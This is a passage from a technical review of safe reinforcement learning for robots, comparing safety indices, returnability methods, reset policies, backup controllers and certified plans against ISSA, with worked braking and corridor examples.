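When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the networks' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The predictions appear to drift back towards situations that were common in training, where the networks agree. They also overestimated the reward from the actions. In a comparison run, a model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds made predictions that became unstable, but its uncertainty rose at the same time.

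A planner that relies on the disagreement could therefore judge a dangerous plan to be safe and its predictions certain. Berger and colleagues measured errors in reward, not in safety cost, and did not test ActSafe itself. Their evidence for the drift, which they present as an observation, comes partly from plots of the best training run.

The results are more favourable for a safeguard that looks one step ahead. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate when it started from familiar states and improved when it started from unfamiliar ones. The disagreement was also informative at the start, before errors had accumulated. UAISSA works under similar conditions because each search starts from the current state.

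Even a one-step check can miss errors that all five networks share. If they train on the same records of gentle braking, they may all predict that hard braking works equally well.

### Penalties for steps already taken

Other methods don't predict the next state at all. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, learn the policy and the safety index together from the steps the robot takes. After each step, the program computes the excess over the transition condition:

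excess = φ(next state) − max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

If φ rises from 0.2 to 0.22 and η is 0.05, the highest allowed value is 0.15, so the excess is 0.07.

The policy learns to maximise reward minus λ(x) × excess, where λ(x) is a penalty weight that a second network sets for each state. That network raises the weight in states where the excess stays positive. The program also changes σ, n and k, but more slowly, to reduce any excess that remains despite the penalty, because a persistent excess suggests that the index leaves no safe action in that state. PPO-Lagrangian instead has one weight for the average cost, so it can offset a violation in one state with caution in another.

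ISSA restores a state to compare several actions from it. Here, each step provides a result for one action, and another network learns to estimate the excess for any state and action by combining results from similar situations, so the program never has to return to a state. But as with PPO-Lagrangian, the network can't learn that an action is dangerous until the robot has taken it or a similar one, so violations are likely early in training.

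Ma and colleagues tested their method in six Safety Gym settings with five seeds each. It had the lowest cost rate over training and was the only method whose final policies had no violations, which is what "zero constraint violation" refers to in the paper. A hand-designed index failed with the larger obstacles. In a separate collision-avoidance test, the agent had a safe action in nearly every state it visited. The learned safe set lay entirely inside the largest set a controller can keep the system in, so it was somewhat too cautious.

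Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, address this excess caution. The 2021 method has no reason to keep the index low, so it may make the robot avoid more states than necessary. They add a penalty on the size of the index,

a (σ + d_min)ⁿ + b k,

where a and b are positive weights. In four Safety Gym settings, the new method earned 8% to 61% more reward than the best competitor without violations. The paper gives the smallest gain as 10.2%, but the rewards it lists, 10.034 and 9.286, make it 8.1%.

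The penalty pushes the index towards the point where safe actions run out, while the excess pushes it back. Zheng and colleagues have no proof that the two reach a balance, but training was stable for all the weights they tried.

Both methods suit simulators that allow only episode resets. Violations in simulation are harmless, and engineers could then use the learned index in a safeguard on the real robot, but that safeguard would still need a model to query.

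### A guaranteed safe region from samples

Samples can also prove that a region is safe without a model of the dynamics. The barrier function that Strong and colleagues learn from one-step transitions comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on probability. They connect the sampled states into triangles and look for a function W that is linear on each triangle. The safe region consists of the states where W is at most zero. At every corner x, some sampled action has to satisfy

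W(next state) + b L c < γ W(x).

Here b is the steepest slope of W, L is a known limit on how sharply the dynamics change, and c is the size of the triangle. γ is zero or positive and can differ between triangles. The term b L c accounts for any variation in the dynamics between the corners, so the condition holds throughout the triangle.

The samples can come from ordinary operation, and one action per state is enough. W is positive outside the triangles, so the method never counts unexplored states as safe. The main risk is underestimating L. An estimate from data without hard braking may be too low for a robot whose wheels lock.

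At the edge of the region, W(x) is zero, so the next state must lie inside the region by more than b L c. A region therefore fails the test if the robot can stay in it only by moving along its edge. For the example robot with k = 0.55, full braking head-on at 2 m/s lowers φ by only 0.015 per step. If W had the same shape as φ, the triangles there could be at most about 0.013 across, measured in metres and metres per second.

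Smaller triangles require more samples, but only where the condition is hard to meet. The number of state variables is a stricter limit. According to Strong and colleagues, standard methods of building the triangles become difficult beyond six variables, and recent methods can handle up to 17. The four-legged robot in the ISSA experiments has 80 state variables.

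## Planning a way back when the real system cannot be reset

Nobody can put a real robot back into the exact state it was in a second ago, so a robot that learns outside a simulator has to make sure it can return to safety itself. Several methods allow an action only if it preserves returnability, meaning that a known path still leads to a safe region afterwards.

The system must be able to return and must also stay within the user's limits. A robot that has just knocked over a vase can still drive home, so every state on the way out and back also has to be in the user's safe set. Requiring returnability rules out states that are harmless in themselves but have no exit, such as the bottom of a pit.

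An early definition, proposed by Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012, was stricter. As Eysenbach and colleagues recount, it counted an action as safe only if the agent could still reach every other state afterwards. Ray and colleagues point out that some irreversible actions, such as gluing, are useful, and this definition would rule them out. A robot that only has to get back to a home region may still glue parts together.

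### Expanding a known safe region

Suppose a robot explores a corridor of five positions and must avoid any position hotter than 50 °C. It starts at position 1 and can measure the temperature only where it stands. Its designers know that temperatures at neighbouring positions differ by at most 10 °C. A one-way door lets the robot move from position 3 to position 4 but not back.

The robot measures 30 °C at position 1, drives to position 2 and measures 20 °C there. The table shows the highest temperature each position could have.

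| Position | After the measurement at 1 | After the measurement at 2 | Way back to position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 °C | 30 °C | Already there |
| 2 | 40 °C | 20 °C | Yes |
| 3 | 50 °C | 30 °C | Yes |
| 4 | 60 °C | 40 °C | None |
| 5 | 70 °C | 50 °C | None |

After the second measurement, all five positions are certain to meet the limit. The robot still must not go through the door, so its safe region is positions 1 to 3.

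A program can find this region by working backwards. It starts with the known safe positions and adds every position from which the robot can reach them in one step. It then repeats this with the enlarged region until there are no more positions to add. If another one-way door led from position 5 to position 1, the first round would add position 5 and the second would add position 4. But if the robot had measured 25 °C at position 2, position 5 could be at 55 °C, so the program would leave it out. It would also leave out position 4, even though that position could be no hotter than 45 °C, because the only way back from there runs through position 5.

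The method grew out of SafeOpt (2015), which expands a set of safe settings but doesn't consider how a robot gets from one to another. SafeMDP (2016) added the restrictions of a physical system, and GoOSE (2019) directed exploration towards a goal. According to *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), these methods do not properly account for random movements, such as a rover skidding on sand.

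Suppose the floor at position 3 is wet, and a robot that tries to drive back to position 2 slips through the door 10% of the time. Shinde and colleagues keep a position only if some action there has a chance of leading back and no chance of leaving the set of candidates. If all five positions start as candidates, the first pass removes 4 and 5 but keeps 3, because a slip from 3 leads to 4, which still counts as a candidate during that pass. The second pass starts with positions 1 to 3 and removes 3, because a slip now leads out of the set. From any position that remains after all passes, the robot can always get back, although it may need many attempts.

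These methods also check that the robot can get to a position safely. Even if the robot could reliably drive back from position 3, it is not allowed to go there if it might overshoot and pass through the door.

Real measurements are noisy, so the program uses a Gaussian process to estimate the measured quantity and its uncertainty. It treats a state as safe only if the upper end of the estimated range is within the limit. The theory assumes that the designers know the transition probabilities, that the measured quantity varies smoothly, and that the robot starts in a region where it can stay safe.

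In simulation, a ground robot had to cross eight maps with hidden danger zones. Each step went in the intended direction 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The robot reached the goal in all 80 trials without violating the safety limit. A version of GoOSE that also checked the next intended state before each move reached the goal in 35% of the trials and violated the limit in the other 65%.

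Without a grid, tracking the set of returnable states is much harder, so the continuous version drops the guarantee of return. In 425 runs, the robot reached the goal 70% of the time, violated the limit 7% of the time, and did neither 23% of the time. When the program gradually reduced its safety margin whenever it ran out of places to explore, success rose to 88% and violations to 10%.

The guarantee of return also disappears when the robot moves objects, because the objects can block its path home. Shinde and colleagues still got useful results in a simulation where an arm had to push past identical-looking containers of different weights without tipping any beyond 18°. With the more cautious of two settings, the arm succeeded in 76% of 55 trials with no violations, compared with 36% success and 51% violations for the baseline. A real arm also got past weighted crisp cans in two layouts.

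### Exploring without a grid

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) keeps the return guarantee in continuous spaces. It assumes that the equations of motion are known and that there are no random disturbances, but the robot doesn't know where the obstacles are. Each plan starts in a known safe region, returns to it within a fixed time T, and stays where the cautious estimate satisfies the safety limit. The method searches for a plan that passes through a point where the uncertainty is at least ε. The robot goes to that point, takes a measurement and follows the rest of the plan back to the safe region.

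Requiring a plan that leads home accounts for braking automatically. The example robot can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. It can't drive straight ahead at that speed with only 0.2 m of certified floor in front of it, because no plan from there leads home.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of measurements n, which satisfies

n / (β_n γ_n) ≤ C / ε².

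Here β_n sets the width of the confidence intervals, γ_n is the most information that n measurements can give about the unknown limit, and C depends on the sensor noise. The proof assumes that β_n γ_n grows more slowly than n, so the inequality can hold for only a finite number of measurements. Halving ε raises the maximum number of measurements at least fourfold. The robot stays safe throughout with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

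They also prove that the robot eventually explores everything it could safely reach and return from, up to the accuracy ε. The proof requires that the robot can approach the edge of the certified area and still turn back. Their counterexample is a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. To learn about an obstacle beyond the edge, it would have to come so close that it could no longer avoid a collision. Their method keeps such a system safe but may leave much of its surroundings unexplored. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually satisfy the condition.

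### Learning how to return

A robot that has no equations or transition probabilities to plan with can learn its way back by trial and error. *Leave no Trace*, by Eysenbach and colleagues, alternates between a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which tries to return the robot to a starting state. A second network learns to predict how well the reset would go after each action. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the network's prediction estimates the probability that the reset succeeds.

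The program checks the value before each forward action. If the value is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the program requests a hard reset, which would require a person's help.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method reached the same final reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets, though it learned more slowly. With a simulated cheetah running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned more reward.

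Practising the return can help even when nothing is irreversible. In one task, the agent had to swing a ball into a cup. An agent trained without resets kept the ball in the cup after its first catch and never learned to catch it again from below. An agent with a reset policy dropped the ball after each attempt and learned the task.

But the robot in the corridor would have to go through the one-way door, and wait for someone to carry it back, before it learned to avoid the door. Experience with a similar state can be enough, but Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. More caution doesn't solve the problem, because it can stop the agent from exploring. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several value networks and compared rules for combining them. In the grid world, the agent stopped exploring under a rule that aborted if any network gave a low value, when the threshold was high.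 It explored efficiently only under a rule that aborted when all the networks gave low values.

A later approach, *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025), computes the way back before training begins. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to find the states from which the robot can still reach a target region by a deadline, whatever disturbances occur within known limits. A safeguard then changes the policy's action as little as necessary to keep the robot in this set of states, which shrinks as the deadline approaches.

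For example, the robot that accelerates and brakes at 4 m/s² and has a top speed of 2 m/s needs 5.5 s to reach a charging station 10 m away, starting and ending at rest. With a minute of battery left, it can explore almost freely at that distance, but with 5.5 s left it has to head straight back.

Begzadić and colleagues trained a policy to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated cart. The safeguard prevented unsafe states and brought the cart back to a safe starting state at the end of each episode, so the program never had to reset it. The system does not have to experience a danger first, but the method requires equations of motion and the reachability calculation, which takes a lot of computation.

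### Backup controllers

A backup controller is often easier to design than a full safety index. For a wheeled robot, it can simply brake to a stop. Before each nominal action u, the safeguard predicts one step with u and then N steps with the backup controller:

x₁ = f(x, u), and x_(t+1) = f(x_t, backup action in x_t).

The check accepts a proposed action u if every predicted state is in the user's safe set and the last state is in a home region, where the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. If the check fails, the robot takes the backup action instead. This is safe because the previous check covered the path the backup controller will now follow.

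For the example robot, the home region is every state in which the robot stands still outside the obstacles. At 2 m/s, the robot covers 0.1 m in a step of 0.05 s and needs another 0.5 m to stop under full braking. With d_min = 0.5 m, it may therefore keep its speed as long as it is at least 1.1 m from the pillar's centre. ISSA's finite-step index intervenes at 1.7 m, so the backup check lets the robot get closer here. But if the backup controller braked at only 1 m/s², the check would intervene at 2.6 m.

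"Implicit safe set" has a different meaning in this literature than in ISSA. In *SafeSpace*, it is the set of states from which the backup controller stays within the limits for a fixed time and ends in a known safe region. The set is implicit because there is usually no formula for the backup controller's path. In ISSA, "implicit" means that the safeguard can access the dynamics only through queries. ISSA has no backup controller, and its safety index defines the set it protects. A state can therefore be in one set and outside the other. For example, at 2 m/s and 1.3 m from the pillar's centre, the robot can still brake safely, but ISSA's φ is above zero.

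### Learning a better backup controller

A single backup controller may protect only a small region, so Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add a learned controller to the engineer-designed ones. In their method, RLBUS, a state counts as safe if at least one controller can return the system to safety from it.

The learned controller cannot make the system less safe, even when it is untrained. The safeguard simulates the controller's path like any other and rejects that path if it leaves the safe set or does not end in a home region. Close to a home region, the learned controller's output blends into that of the engineers' controller, which can hold the system there. Training rewards the learned controller for paths with a large safety margin, so the region it can protect grows.

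Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The pendulum had to stay within about 151° of upright and move slower than 2 radians per second. The engineers' two controllers could hold it upright or at 90°, but the task was to hold it at about 46°, outside the region they could protect. After training, the protected region included the target.

Ordinary reinforcement learning violated the limits several times. Training with the two fixed controllers and with RLBUS caused no violations, and RLBUS earned more reward. The guarantee assumes exact equations of motion, and the pendulum has only two state variables, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on walking robots.

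### Learning the dynamics behind a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the requirement for exact equations. The safeguard predicts the path with a Gaussian process and represents the uncertainty at each step as an ellipsoid. Every ellipsoid must lie within the user's limits, and the last must also lie inside the home region. If either condition fails, the backup controller takes over.

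The designers also choose the risk they accept per step. With a risk of 0.01% per step and episodes of 1,000 steps, the total risk per episode is at most 10%. The guarantee also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that a Gaussian fits the real distribution well.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the method with four others in ten simulated settings, with five runs each. At the end of training, the method had no violations in any setting, and in seven it had the highest reward, including ties, among the methods without violations. Some violations did occur early in training, before the model was accurate enough. A safe backup controller is therefore not enough if the safeguard does not use it at the right times.

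The hardest setting was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The safeguard intervened at every step, so the policy never controlled the robot, which earned exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright. Engineers had designed the backup controller by linearising the simulator's dynamics around a single posture, and the region it could protect was too small for hopping. Although the safeguard learned the dynamics from data, the backup controller relied on prior knowledge of the same system.

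### Certifying whole runs

Engineers can also check a complete plan before starting a run. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) start with at least one plan that is known to be safe and to end in a region where a new run can begin. From the runs so far, they learn how the system moves, how likely each plan is to be safe, and how likely it is to end in that region. They then choose the plan they are most uncertain about, considering only plans for which cautious estimates of both probabilities exceed the required levels.

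Under smoothness assumptions, all chosen plans provably meet both requirements with high probability. This guarantee can require a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, N rounds may need on the order of N³ runs per plan, so ten rounds could need about 1,000 runs per plan, ignoring constants.

Their safety requirement applies to each moment separately. With an allowed risk of 10%, a plan can meet the requirement even if 10% of runs are outside the safe region at one moment and a different 10% are outside it at another, so that 20% of runs are unsafe at some point.

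In the test, a simulated vehicle had to stay inside a square with sides of 20 units and end each run within 2.5 units of the centre. A patch of strong random disturbances made some routes risky. Each plan consisted of two directions of travel, and then a hand-designed controller steered the vehicle back. With an allowed risk of 10%, the vehicle explored only a small share of the possible plans. Over 1,000 plans, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when exploration was unrestricted. Brogat-Motte and colleagues attribute the larger error to the smaller range of plans tested. The predicted probabilities fall towards zero far from the data, so the program probably rejected many safe plans.

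### Comparison with ISSA

Unlike ISSA, these methods do not need to restore a simulator's state during training, but most have an additional requirement, such as a safe starting region or a backup controller.

| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Main source of excess caution | Must a simulator restore states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSA | Black-box dynamics and limits on relative speed, acceleration and turning | The index slows the robot early near obstacles | Yes, the current state |
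| Expanding a safe region | Starting region, smoothness limit and known dynamics or transition probabilities | States stay off limits until nearby measurements clear them | No |
| Learned reset policy | A way to recognise a successful reset | High threshold for early aborts | No |
| Reachability with a deadline | Equations of motion, limits on disturbances and a target region | Preparation for the worst disturbances | No |
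| Backup controller with known equations | Equations, backup controller and home region | Weak backup controller or short prediction | No |
| Backup controller with a learned model | Backup controller, home region and smooth dynamics | Small home region and model uncertainty | No |
| Certified plans | One plan known to be safe and resettable, and smooth dynamics | Untested plans | No, but it needs repeated runs from similar starting states |

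With known equations or a learned model, a program can predict from any state. If engineers use a black-box simulator for the backup check, they have to load the robot's current state into it, as with ISSA. Braking from 2 m/s takes ten steps of 0.05 s, so each check of the example robot takes 11 simulated steps. ISSA needs only one query if the nominal action is safe, but around a hundred to find a replacement. The backup check needs no search because the replacement action is already known, but the robot brakes fully even when a slight turn would be enough.

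A way back can also close after the program has approved it, for example if someone parks a trolley behind the exploring robot. A backup controller that only brakes is less vulnerable to this, because it needs half a metre of free floor for half a second, not a clear corridor.
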